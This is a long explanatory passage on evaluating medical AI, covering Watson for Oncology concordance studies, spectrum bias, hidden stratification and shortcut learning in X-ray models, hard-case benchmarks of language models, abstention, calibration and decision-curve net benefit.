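The models' small lead on the 3–2 cases doesn't show that they read those X-rays better, because matching one panel's narrow vote is mostly luck. If 60% of radiologists would report a finding, a panel of five will vote for it only 68% of the time, and two such panels will agree only 57% of the time. The unanimous cases included few positives for the rarer findings, so the scores for those findings are imprecise.

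### Watson for Oncology

Companies have used agreement with experts to sell medical software. IBM worked with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York to develop Watson for Oncology, which recommends cancer treatments. A hospital enters a patient's details, and the system sorts possible treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by the health news site STAT, reports that the New York doctors decided what the system should recommend for each kind of patient. They trained it on their own treatment preferences, not on data about which patients had lived longer.

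The best-known test took place at Manipal Comprehensive Cancer Center in Bengaluru, India. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018) compared Watson's advice on 638 breast cancers from 2014 to 2016 with the decisions of the hospital's tumour board, a group of specialists who plan treatment together. The two agreed in 93% of cases. Three of the eleven authors worked for IBM's Watson Health division, and a fourth had retired from IBM.

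Two choices in the design account for about half of that figure. The team counted a match if the board's treatment was in either the "recommended" or the "for consideration" group. It also asked the board to reconsider every case that did not match at first, because new treatments had appeared since some of the original decisions. The board did this without seeing the system's advice. Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, took the earlier figures from the full paper:

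| What counts as a match | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The board's original decision was a "recommended" treatment | 46% |
| The original decision was "recommended" or "for consideration" | 73% |
| The same, after the board reconsidered the cases that did not match | 93% |

Coiera objects that the paper does not give the length of the "for consideration" list. A long list would often contain the board's choice, whatever the list's quality. He also points out that the second review could only raise the rate, because the board did not reconsider the cases that had already matched. Judging by the percentages, about 466 cases matched at first and 172 did not, and around 128 of the 172 became matches. If the board had also reconsidered the 466 and changed a tenth of them to treatments outside the system's two lists, the final rate would have been about 86%. Updating old decisions was reasonable, but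 a fair comparison would have updated all of them.

The study also left out four rarer types of breast cancer because IBM had not trained the system on them. Two cancer doctors at the hospital read the records and entered the data by hand, and Coiera found no check on whether they would have entered the same case in the same way. Some of the agreement may therefore come from how they prepared the cases.

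Agreement also varied widely between patients. Somashekhar and colleagues found less agreement for stage I and stage IV cancers than for stages II and III, and less for most older age groups than for patients under 45. Before the second review, agreement was 79% for the 514 cancers that had not spread to other parts of the body and 46% for the 124 that had, according to The Hospitalist's report on a 2016 conference presentation of the study. It was 35% for cancers that had spread and lacked HER2, a protein that some drugs target. Somashekhar attributed this to the many treatments possible for these patients, which create more ways to differ. By the same reasoning, agreement is easier to reach when there are few treatments to choose from, so it is weaker evidence of skill in those cases.

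Results from other hospitals varied even more. The figures for India, Thailand and South Korea come from IBM's *A Trusted Treatment Option from Watson* and Business Insider's *Here's how often IBM's Watson agrees with doctors*, and Scientific American reports the Danish one:

| Country | Cases | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| India | 112 lung cancers | 96% |
| India | 124 rectal cancers | 93% |
| India | 126 colon cancers | 81% |
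| Thailand | Several cancers | 83% |
| South Korea | High-risk colon cancers | 73% |
| South Korea | 185 gastric cancers | 49% |
| Denmark | 31 virtual patients | About 33% |

IBM attributed the low Korean figure to differences in treatment guidelines and available drugs. In *Physicians’ Perceptions of and Satisfaction With Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Treatment*, Emani, Rui and colleagues give cost as another reason for disagreement. Doctors in China sometimes chose chemotherapy because their patients could not afford the drug the system recommended.

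The Danish pilot took place in 2017 at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. For *Concordance as evidence in the Watson for Oncology decision-support system*, Tupasela and Di Nucci (2020) interviewed people involved in this and similar projects. About a third of the system's recommendations matched Danish best practice, a third were somewhat similar and a third completely different. The Danish oncologists thought the system gave too much weight to American studies, some of which European doctors disregard. The hospital did not buy the system.

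IBM released new versions over this period, and hospitals entered different amounts of data, so the rates are not strictly comparable. But a range from 33% to 96% is hard to explain by software changes alone. The system passed on the preferences of one New York hospital, so the rates probably reflect mainly how closely each hospital's practice matched the New York hospital's, and they do not measure whose patients did better.

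In 2018 STAT obtained internal documents that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". Fortune (2018) wrote that the report attributed the errors to training on hypothetical cases instead of real patients' data, and that no patients were harmed. IBM replied that the account was neither accurate nor timely, and that 230 hospitals were using its cancer and genomics products. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the data and analytics assets of Watson Health to Francisco Partners, an investment firm.

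### Was agreement a reasonable first check?

Andrew Norden, the IBM division's deputy chief health officer and a co-author of the Indian study, told Business Insider that agreement was not "the ultimate endpoint we're interested in", but that the company could measure it fairly quickly. Studies of survival would take longer. Business Insider adds that a system which always agreed with doctors would be of little use to them. IBM compared the system to a colleague's second opinion, which can confirm a doctor's plan or prompt a better one.

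This defence is partly right. Survival studies in cancer do take years, and a developer should find out early whether a system gives advice that specialists consider absurd. The Danish pilot was a good check of this kind, because 31 virtual patients were enough to show that the system did not suit Danish practice.

With this defence, no agreement rate would count against the product, because 96% is taken as reassuring and 49% as a sign that the doctors are getting valuable new ideas. Tupasela and Di Nucci point out that an agreement rate can't show which side is right when the system and the doctors disagree, and that if both choose a poor treatment, their agreement gives the doctors false confidence.

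To find out whether disagreement is valuable, researchers have to examine the disagreements, for example by showing independent specialists both recommendations without revealing which came from the software, or by counting how often doctors change their plans after seeing its advice. An IBM-funded review by Emani and colleagues cites a study in which an Indian tumour board changed 136 of 1,000 treatment decisions after seeing information from Watson for Oncology. In 55% of those cases, the system had supplied evidence about newer treatments. This supports IBM's argument better than any agreement rate, because it shows that the system affected decisions, but it does not establish that the new decisions were better for the patients.

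The timing also weakens this defence, because a first check belongs before a product goes on sale. Scientific American found that by 2017 IBM had been selling the system for three years, at $200 to $1,000 per patient, without completing a study of its effect on doctors or patients. Tupasela and Di Nucci note that IBM also used agreement rates to advertise the system on its website. pharmaphorum's *Studies show IBM Watson reaches mostly same cancer decisions as doctors* noted at the time that the studies did not suggest the technology could improve decisions.

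### When agreement is a fair target

Agreement with experts is a sensible goal when a model is meant to reproduce their work. A hospital may want software that outlines organs on a scan as its own specialists would, or that sends referrals to the department a senior nurse would choose. For referrals, there may be no right answer beyond the hospital's own policy. Matching good specialists could also be a large improvement in a place that has none, which is the use Somashekhar and colleagues suggest for Watson for Oncology. That argument holds only if the specialists' decisions suit the new place, including its drugs, budgets and patients.

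Labels also need to be consistent from one expert to another. Before scoring a model, developers can check how often another expert, labeling the same cases, matches the reference labels. If that expert matches 70% of them, a model that matches 68% does about as well as a person could. A model that matches 95% has probably learned the habits of the particular people who labeled the cases.

There are often stronger standards for determining whether a patient has a disease. A pathologist examining a biopsy still gives an expert's opinion, but it is based on the tissue itself, which is much better evidence than a photograph. But doctors seldom take biopsies from people who seem healthy. Suppose 50 patients have cancer, a model flags 40 of them, and only flagged patients get a biopsy. The ten missed cancers are never counted, so the model's sensitivity appears to be 100% when it is really 80%.

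Follow-up can catch some of those cases. If a patient with a clear scan develops cancer in the same place within a year or two, the scan may well have contained early signs. A prognostic model such as QRISK3 predicts the later event itself, so researchers can count heart attacks and strokes without asking anyone to interpret an image. But follow-up takes years, researchers lose contact with some patients, and treatment can prevent an event that the model correctly predicted. A few conditions, including sepsis, also have competing definitions, so researchers must choose one before they can count cases.

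Treatment recommendations are harder to check, because nobody can observe how a patient would have done on the treatment they did not receive. Researchers have to compare groups of patients, preferably in a randomised trial.

A team that cannot apply a strong standard to every case can apply one to a random sample. If follow-up confirms 180 of 200 sampled labels, the estimate of L is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 85% to 94%. The team can then work out what the model's agreement rate implies about accuracy. It can also measure accuracy directly by comparing the model's output with the follow-up results in the same 200 cases.

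## Hard cases: what an average conceals

Even when labels are correct and positive cases are plentiful, an overall score mixes cases that almost anyone would get right with cases that many specialists get wrong. The hard cases are not always the rare ones. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a model trained to sort X-rays of limbs into normal and abnormal. Metal hardware had a prevalence of only 11%, but the model recognised it almost perfectly (an AUROC of 0.98). Degenerative joint disease had a prevalence of 43%, but its AUROC was only 0.76. Its signs are subtle, and the original labels marked only 60% of these cases as abnormal, so the model probably learned from many mislabelled examples.

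### How the mix of cases sets the score

Suppose a model is right in 99% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones. If 10% of a clinic's cases are hard, the model's accuracy there is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 60% = 95.1%. At a referral hospital where 40% of cases are hard, its accuracy is 0.6 × 99% + 0.4 × 60% = 83.4%.

In 1,000 cases at the clinic, the model makes 49 errors, and 40 of them fall among the 100 hard cases. A patient with a hard case therefore has a 40% chance of a wrong answer, even though the model is 95% accurate overall.

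The mix can also decide which of two models looks better. Model B below is worse than model A on easy cases and much better on hard ones:

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | Accuracy if 10% are hard | Accuracy if 40% are hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 99% | 60% | 95.1% | 83.4% |
| **Model B** | 94% | 90% | 93.6% | 92.4% |

Model B scores higher wherever more than about 14% of cases are hard, so a referral hospital that relied on the clinic's figures would buy the model that scores lower on its own cases.

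### Testing on the clearly sick and the clearly healthy

Researchers can end up with an easy mix of cases without meaning to. In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (1978), Ransohoff and Feinstein asked why many medical tests had looked promising at first but later proved worthless. They reviewed a series of studies and found two main faults. Some studies covered too narrow a range of sick and healthy people, which made the tests look better than they were. In others, the people interpreting the test and the people making the diagnosis had not worked independently.

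Researchers now call the first fault spectrum bias. It often arises when they recruit sick and healthy people separately. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* explains that such studies don't start with people whose condition is unknown, so they tend to include people whose condition is unusually clear.

Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that many diseases are diagnosed by a cut-off on a continuous scale. Diabetes, for example, can be diagnosed at a fasting glucose of 7.0 mmol/L or more. A measurement error of 0.3 can change the diagnosis of someone whose true level is 7.1, but not of someone at 12. The number of errors therefore depends on how many people are near the cut-off, and a study of severe cases and healthy volunteers includes few such people.

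In one hypothetical example, a test for bacterial infection has 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity in a study of 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 people from an orthopaedic clinic. In the general population, it has 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity. If 10% of a family doctor's patients with cold symptoms have a bacterial infection, the share of positive results that are correct (the PPV) would be 78% using the clinic figures but 50% using the population figures. Adjusting the PPV for local prevalence therefore corrects only part of the error, because sensitivity and specificity also differ between groups of patients.

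Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, measured the effect on real blood samples. They took 856 samples from a survey of residents of Tirschenreuth, a German district that the first wave of COVID-19 hit hard, and ran several antibody tests on them. Their reference standard was a laboratory assay of how well each sample blocked a harmless stand-in for the virus, with a reading of 20 or more counting as positive. They then removed the 241 samples with readings between 1 and 100 and scored the tests again:

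| Antibody test | Sensitivity, all samples | Sensitivity, borderline samples removed |
|---|---|---|
| Roche, spike protein | 97.2% | 99.5% |
| Roche, nucleoprotein | 93.9% | 100% |
| The team's own test | 89.2% | 98.2% |
| YHLO | 85.3% | 95.9% |

Specificity hardly changed. The gap between the best and worst tests shrank from 12 points to four, so removing the borderline samples also hid most of the difference between the products. The higher figures were close to the manufacturers' published figures. Some apparent misses among borderline samples may be errors by the reference assay, which is least reliable near its cut-off. That is a reason to treat those results with caution, but people with borderline antibody levels will still take the test.

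### Dangerous subtypes inside a broad label

A test set that includes the full range of patients can still hide a model's weakness if its labels are too broad. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification. A label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that look different and carry different risks. A model can do well on the common kinds while missing a dangerous one.

A model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays had an AUROC of 0.87 for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. Researchers then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether a drain was visible. The AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without, and 80% of the cases had one.

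The overall figure thus came mostly from patients whose doctors had already found and treated the pneumothorax. The model did worst on untreated cases, which can be fatal and are the ones where an alert would help.

A hip-fracture model from an Australian hospital had a smaller weakness of the same kind. It had an AUROC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of all fractures, but only 90.0% of subtle ones. The 90.0% figure is imprecise because the test included just 38 subtle fractures. Still, radiologists most need help with subtle fractures, since they can see badly displaced ones for themselves.

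### Shortcuts

The chest drain is a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. Between 2018 and 2021, several teams found that X-ray models relied on such features.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on X-rays from two institutions. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The network's AUROC was 0.931 on held-out images from both institutions combined, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone.

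This is possible because AUROC compares pairs of cases, one with the disease and one without. In nearly three-quarters of the pairs in the pooled data, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the patient without it is from NIH. Anyone who can tell which institution took an X-ray can rank those pairs correctly without looking at the lungs. Zech and colleagues found that ranking the images by institution alone gave an AUROC of 0.861, and a network could identify the institution from the image more than 99.9% of the time.

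The model scored 0.815 on a set of X-rays from Indiana that included only 39 pneumonia cases. The team then built training sets that differed only in the pneumonia rates at the two institutions supplying the images. When the two rates were the same, the model did about as well on the Indiana X-rays as on held-out images. When one rate was ten times the other, the score on held-out images rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana.

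During the pandemic, researchers at the University of Washington found similar faults in models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Models trained on images from a single region also did worse on outside data, according to the university's Allen School (2021), although some people had assumed that such images would contain fewer shortcuts. DeGrave, one of the researchers, thought hospitals were unlikely to have used these models widely.

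These models are old, but later teams found the same kinds of failure. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reported that performance on two large collections fell when the test left out images containing chest drains. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for groups with low accuracy without defining the groups in advance. They trained a model to detect enlarged hearts on chest X-rays and used a program to sort the test images into 15 groups by similarity. Accuracy was about 90% in most groups but below 60% in some. No group was that weak when they split the images by 20 recorded attributes, including age and sex.

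The same method found a group of 738 skin lesions, 17 of them malignant, on which another model had 5% accuracy, so the model must have flagged about 95% of the benign lesions in the group. This is less alarming than it looks, because the sorting program used the model's predictions as well as the images and may have gathered many of its false alarms into one group.

### Recent tests on hard material

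Some researchers now build tests entirely from difficult cases. For *ClinEdge* (October 2026), Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan gave 32 such cases to seven AI systems: ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Fable 5, Microsoft Copilot, DeepSeek Vision, Sarvam 105B and Perplexity Sonar 2.0. The cases came from real patients, mainly in orthopaedics, and nearly all included an X-ray or other image. Each had a feature, such as an easily overlooked second fracture, that specialists expected to mislead a system relying on familiar patterns.

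An orthopaedic surgeon graded all 224 answers against what had happened to the patient, and 19 other physicians reviewed the grades. Only 47 (21%) passed. Individual systems passed between five and eight cases, too small a difference to rank them. All seven failed the same 11 cases, and on one hip X-ray they all missed the same second fracture. In nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most systems chose the same wrong option, so checking one system's answer against another's would often have confirmed the mistake. However, several of the wrong options matched answers that the systems had come up with on their own elsewhere in the test, so the systems were unusually likely to choose them.

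The test also has only 26 separate scenarios, because six appear twice, once as multiple choice and once as an open question. In 16 of the 42 matched pairs of answers, a system passed one version and failed the other. Each system answered each case only once, and Sharma and colleagues did not test any physicians. They may offer paid testing on the 28 unpublished cases. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which these results do not cover.

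Ilić, Marić and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Diagnosis of Skeletal Dysplasias in Pediatric Patients*, did include human experts. Skeletal dysplasias are inherited disorders of bone and cartilage growth. The team wrote summaries of 45 children whose diagnoses genetic tests had confirmed, and gave them to two language models and to two specialists, a paediatric endocrinologist and a paediatric orthopaedic surgeon. Each could suggest three diagnoses, and the specialists then agreed on a joint answer. The table shows how often the suggestions included the right one:

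| | GPT-4 | DeepSeek Medical | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rare disorders (21 children)** | 18 (86%) | 17 (81%) | 18 (86%) |
| **Ultra-rare disorders (24 children)** | 10 (42%) | 12 (50%) | 19 (79%) |
| **All 45 children** | 28 (62%) | 29 (64%) | 37 (82%) |

The ultra-rare disorders were much harder than the others for the models but only slightly harder for the specialists, so difficulty depends partly on who or what is answering. Ilić and colleagues suggest that the models' training data contained too little about these disorders. Both models were 2024 versions and are now well out of date, so the gap may be different today.

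A study from Berlin used doctors' own doubts to identify hard cases. Walter-Rittel, Gorodetski and colleagues (2026), in *CT Radiomics Models Did Not Outperform Experts in Predicting [68Ga]Ga-PSMA-PET Positivity*, tested whether CT scans could show which lymph nodes prostate cancer had reached. They built statistical models from measurements such as a node's density and used a more sensitive scan, PSMA-PET, as the reference standard. On 417 test nodes, the models were right 77–85% of the time and two expert radiologists were right 95% of the time, but the models caught more of the positive nodes (85–91% against 76%).

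The radiologists rated each node as very likely benign, probably benign, probably malignant or very likely malignant. The models' sensitivity, specificity and accuracy fell by an average of 10% on the nodes rated only "probably", which are the ones where a doctor is most likely to want a second opinion. The drop may be larger in practice, because the team preferred larger nodes and obvious metastases when choosing which to include.

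### What a low score on a hard test means

Developers can fairly reply that a product shouldn't be judged by its worst cases. Sharma and colleagues agree, and warn against reading their failure rates as everyday error rates. Suppose a system passes 21% of cases as hard as theirs and 97% of all others. It passes 95.5% overall if the hard cases make up 2% of a clinic's work, but 81.8% if they make up 20%. ClinEdge doesn't estimate how common such cases are.

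Experts also fail on many of the cases that models get wrong. The dermatologists whom Cino and colleagues tested correctly diagnosed fewer than a third of the images that the neural networks had misclassified. DeepSeek correctly diagnosed only one of the eight children whom the specialists in the dysplasia study misdiagnosed. Sharma and colleagues write that a surgical trainee should be able to handle the cases in their study, but they didn't test physicians, so they can't show how many trainees would succeed.

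For a fair comparison, people and models need to see the same cases with the same information, as they did in the dysplasia study. Graders should not know who gave which answer. Researchers should also choose the cases without looking at either side's mistakes. A model scores zero on a set of cases it got wrong, so any doctor who gets one right will look better. Likewise, DeepSeek looks better than the specialists on the eight cases they missed because it got one of them right, but it also missed nine children whom the specialists got right.

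The results then need to be weighted to match the mix of patients where the model will be used. Just over half of the children in the dysplasia study had ultra-rare disorders, and the specialists' overall accuracy was 20 points higher than GPT-4's. If success rates for ultra-rare and other disorders stayed the same, at a clinic where only 10% of such children had ultra-rare disorders, the specialists would diagnose 85% of the children correctly and GPT-4 81%. The average gap would be only four points, but a child with an ultra-rare disorder would still be almost twice as likely to get the right diagnosis from the specialists.

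### Finding the weak spots

The obvious remedy is to report results separately for each kind of case. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find the groups that matter. Experts can list the important subtypes in advance and label the test set accordingly, which is slow and misses any subtype they don't think of. They can also look for a pattern in the model's errors, which is how the radiologist noticed the missing chest drains, but they can overlook one, especially if it affects few patients. Finally, a program can group similar images automatically. When the team tried this on the pneumothorax cases, drains were visible in 17% of the group with the most errors and 84% of the group with the fewest. On the limb X-rays, the same method did not separate the subtypes.

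*Beyond Metadata* (2026) proposes CAPRA, an automatic grouping method for use when patient records are missing or incomplete. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out a problem with grouping images by a network's internal description of them. Training encourages networks to discard irrelevant details, such as how the image was taken, so the description may lack the detail that explains the errors. Even when a program finds a group on which the model performs poorly, a person still has to work out what its members have in common.

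Small groups give imprecise figures, and some will look bad by luck. If a team checks 20 independent groups at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to differ when none does. A group that looks bad therefore needs a second test on new cases.

Reviewers should also consider how much harm each error does. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought the poor result on degenerative joint disease was unlikely to matter clinically, because the condition is rarely urgent or unexpected. Suppose one model misses 40 cases of it and two untreated pneumothoraces, while another misses 70 and none. If a missed pneumothorax is 50 times as bad as a missed case of joint disease, the first model's errors add up to 140 and the second's to 70, even though the second makes more errors. Doctors and patients may dispute the weight of 50, which is a judgement. Reviewers can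 also count only the errors that occurred in the test, and a test of 1,000 cases will probably not include a deadly mistake that happens once in 10,000.

### Letting the model pass a case to a person

A model can also give no answer when its confidence is low. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, gives the example of a bone-marrow cell that a model rates as 52% likely to be a plasma cell and 48% likely to be another type. Plasma cells are central to diagnosing multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, so reporting only "plasma cell" could contribute to a decision to start chemotherapy. Gitau argues that the model should send such cells to a specialist.

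A confidence cut-off works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. In ClinEdge, no system expressed doubt, asked for a better image or declined to answer on any case that it failed. In the dysplasia study, the models and specialists rated their confidence from 1 to 5. GPT-4 averaged 4.8 when right and 4.0 when wrong, and DeepSeek averaged 4.8 and 4.5, so a cut-off would catch some errors and miss many others. The specialists were hardly better at judging their own answers, averaging 4.9 when right and 4.6 when wrong.

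Declining cases also changes what the reported accuracy means. If model A passes 80 of the clinic's 100 hard cases and 20 of its 900 easy ones to doctors, it keeps 20 hard cases and 880 easy ones. At its usual rates, it gets about 883 of these 900 remaining cases right, so its developers can report 98.1% accuracy instead of 95.1%.

If the doctors do no better than the model on the 100 cases they receive, the clinic still gets 951 of the 1,000 right. If they get 85% of the hard ones right, the total rises to 971, or 97.1%. The benefit depends entirely on how well the doctors handle the passed cases, which the 98.1% figure excludes.

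Sensitivity can mislead in the same way. If 100 patients have a disease and the model gives no answer for 40 of them, finding 57 of the other 60 gives it a sensitivity of 95%. But it has found only 57 of the 100, and the other 43 depend on the doctors. Developers who let a model leave cases unanswered should report how many it left, how many of those had the disease, and how many cases the doctors and the model together got right.

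Begg and McNeil (1988), in *Assessment of radiologic tests*, listed the omission of uninterpretable results among the biases that affect studies of radiology. Developers can introduce the same bias before they test a model by removing blurred images or incomplete records, just as some leave out cases on which the experts disagree. If they report how many cases they removed, readers can at least calculate the model's worst-case accuracy by counting all of those cases as errors.

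## From a score to a decision: thresholds, calibration and net benefit

Anyone who acts on a model's output judges how bad one kind of error is compared with another when they choose a cut-off, even if they just keep the software's default. Many reviewers would rather avoid such judgements, for example that a missed pneumothorax is 50 times as bad as a missed case of joint disease. The value of a flag depends on the action it leads to, such as a biopsy, a drug or a conversation, and on how much that action helps people who have the condition and harms people who don't.

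### What a threshold implies

A decision threshold is the risk at or above which someone acts. Suppose a doctor recommends a biopsy to any man whose risk of aggressive prostate cancer is at least 10%. Of 100 men with a risk of exactly 10%, ten have the cancer and 90 don't, so the doctor accepts nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found. Men at higher risk have fewer unnecessary biopsies per cancer found, so the ratio among all men biopsied should be lower than nine to one.

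Choosing a 5% threshold means accepting 19 false alarms for each true case. At 20% the number falls to four, and at 50% to one. In *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) note that people often use 50% by default, which treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. They suggest a low threshold for statins, which do relatively little harm, and a higher one for major cancer surgery.

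The threshold also depends on how well the treatment works. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks but gives 1% of the people who take it a stroke or a serious bleed. If these are as bad as a heart attack, the drug's benefit equals its harm for someone with a 10% risk of heart attack, because it lowers that risk by one percentage point and adds a 1% risk of a stroke or serious bleed. For a drug that prevented 20% of heart attacks with the same side effects, benefit would equal harm at a 5% risk. A better drug can therefore lower the treatment threshold without any change to the model.

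### Good ranking with wrong risks

A threshold works as intended only if the model's risk estimates are about right. Calibration is the match between predicted risks and observed frequencies: of the people given a 10% risk, about 10% should turn out to have the condition. A model can rank people well and still fail this test. The one below sorts 1,000 patients into three groups:

| Group | Patients | With the condition | Observed rate | Predicted risk |
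|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | 100 | 80 | 80% | 30% |
| **Middle** | 400 | 100 | 25% | 9% |
| **Low** | 500 | 20 | 4% | 1% |

The model ranks the groups in the right order, and its AUROC is 0.82 if tied pairs count as half. But doctors with a 10% threshold will act only on the high group and miss 120 of the 200 cases. Among the 900 patients they don't act on, 13% have the condition, which is above the threshold, so the doctors would have done better to ignore the model and act on everyone.

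Now suppose the predicted risks are 95%, 45% and 10%, and doctors consider an operation worthwhile only above a 40% risk. They operate on the high and middle groups, 500 people in all, of whom 36% have the condition. That is below their threshold, so operating on no one would have been better, even though the AUROC is still 0.82.

Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, explains that underestimated risks are most likely to do this kind of damage at thresholds below the prevalence (here 20%), and overestimated risks at thresholds above it. But poor calibration does not always change a decision. If the predicted risks were 60%, 15% and 2%, they would all be too low, but a doctor with a 10% threshold would act on the same people as with the correct risks.

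Developers can often repair calibration without rebuilding the model. In the first example, they would replace 30%, 9% and 1% with 80%, 25% and 4%, much as Van Calster and colleagues corrected ADNEX. They need outcome data from patients like those the model will be used for, since a correction fitted to one hospital may be wrong for another.

### Deriving net benefit

Net benefit puts misses and false alarms on one scale. Let G be the gain from acting on someone who has the condition, and H the harm from acting on someone who doesn't. For a person with risk p, acting brings an expected gain of p × G and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. At the decision threshold the two are equal, so

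H/G = p/(1 − p)

Compared with doing nothing, acting on a model's flags brings a total benefit of TP × G − FP × H, where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. Dividing by G and by the number of people, n, gives

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

Net benefit is measured in true positives per person, so a value of 0.02 is equivalent to finding 20 cases per 1,000 people with no false positives.

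Suppose 50 of 1,000 people have a condition. Model A finds 10 of them and raises 5 false alarms, so its accuracy is 95.5%. Model B finds 40 and raises 150 false alarms, so its accuracy is 84%, below the 95% from labeling everyone negative.

At a 10% threshold, each false alarm counts for one-ninth of a true positive. Model A's net benefit is 0.010 − 0.005/9, or about 0.009, and model B's is 0.040 − 0.150/9, or about 0.023. Per 1,000 people, model B finds 30 more cases but raises 145 more false alarms. That is just under five false alarms for each extra case, well below the nine that would cancel out the benefit of finding it.

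At a 50% threshold, a false alarm cancels a true positive. Model A then scores 0.005 and model B scores −0.110. The table adds the two strategies that need no model:

| Threshold | Model A | Model B | Act on everyone | Act on no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.038 | 0.040 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.010 | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.009 | 0.023 | −0.056 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.009 | 0.003 | −0.188 | 0 |
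| 50% | 0.005 | −0.110 | −0.900 | 0 |

Acting on everyone is best at a threshold of 1%, model B is best from just above 1% to about 17%, and model A is best from there to 67%. Someone choosing by accuracy alone would have picked model A at every threshold.

Hoessly gives a shortcut for finding these limits. A model beats acting on no one if its PPV is above the threshold, and it beats acting on everyone if the share of unflagged people who have the condition is below the threshold. Model B's PPV is 21%, and 1.2% of the people it doesn't flag have the condition, so it beats both defaults at any threshold between 1.2% and 21%. For model A, the range is 4.1% to 67%.

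The table treats each model as a yes-or-no test that flags the same people at every threshold. A model that outputs a risk for each person flags fewer people as the threshold rises, so an analyst has to recount the true and false positives at each threshold.

### Reading a decision curve

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, with one line for each model and one for each default strategy. The line for acting on no one is flat at zero. The line for acting on everyone starts at the prevalence and falls, reaching zero where the threshold equals the prevalence. A reader should decide which thresholds are reasonable for the action, then see which line is highest over that range. If one line is highest throughout, people can disagree about the exact threshold and still agree on the strategy.

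*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) gives the example of a hypothetical blood marker for prostate cancer. Of 100 men who would normally all be biopsied, 25 have aggressive cancer. The marker is positive in 72 men, 22 of whom have aggressive cancer. Biopsying only those 72 would spare 25 men an unnecessary biopsy but miss three cancers, which is about eight unnecessary biopsies avoided per missed cancer. A doctor who biopsies at a 10% risk of aggressive cancer would accept nine unnecessary biopsies to find one cancer, so biopsying everyone is slightly better (a net benefit of 0.167 against 0.164). Using the marker is better at thresholds above about 11%.

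When everyone currently gets the intervention, net benefit can be easier to understand as interventions avoided. At a 10% threshold, model B's net benefit is 0.079 higher than that of acting on everyone. Multiplying this difference by nine converts it to a net reduction of about 710 false alarms per 1,000 people. Model B avoids 800 false alarms, but it also misses ten cases, and each missed case offsets nine avoided false alarms.

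*Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) describes a convention that calls a model clinically harmful if it falls below the better default at any threshold. This is strict, because that threshold may be one nobody would use. But a model can also fall short at a threshold in common use. Vickers and colleagues cite a UK comparison of two cardiovascular risk models, in which the older Framingham model had zero or negative net benefit at one widely used cut-off, while QRISK did better.

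*Robust and Explainable Bicuspid Aortic Valve Diagnosis Using Stacked Ensembles on Echocardiography* (2026) tests a model for detecting a common heart valve malformation on ultrasound. The model does better than treating everyone as positive at thresholds above about 23%, but slightly worse below that. Its usefulness therefore depends on what happens after a scan is flagged. If a flag only prompts a specialist to look at the scan again, 23% is probably far too high a threshold, and the specialist might as well look at every scan in a group like this one. The malformation was relatively common among the patients studied, so the result could be quite different in ordinary screening.

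### Two calculators for prostate biopsy

Doctors often recommend a biopsy to men with a raised level of PSA, a protein the prostate releases into the blood. Many of these men turn out not to have cancer, so researchers have built risk calculators to spare some of them the procedure. *Prospective multi-institutional study evaluating the performance of prostate cancer risk calculators* (Nam, Kattan and colleagues, 2011) tested two of these calculators on 2,130 men who had biopsies at five centres. The biopsies found cancer in 867 of the men (40.7%).

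The Sunnybrook calculator ranked the men better than the PCPT calculator (AUROC 0.67 versus 0.61) but was somewhat miscalibrated. A urologist can't decide from these facts alone which calculator to use, or whether to use either. The decision curve showed that neither had a higher net benefit than biopsying every man with a raised PSA unless the risk threshold for biopsy was above about 30%. Few men would require a risk of cancer that high before agreeing to a biopsy.

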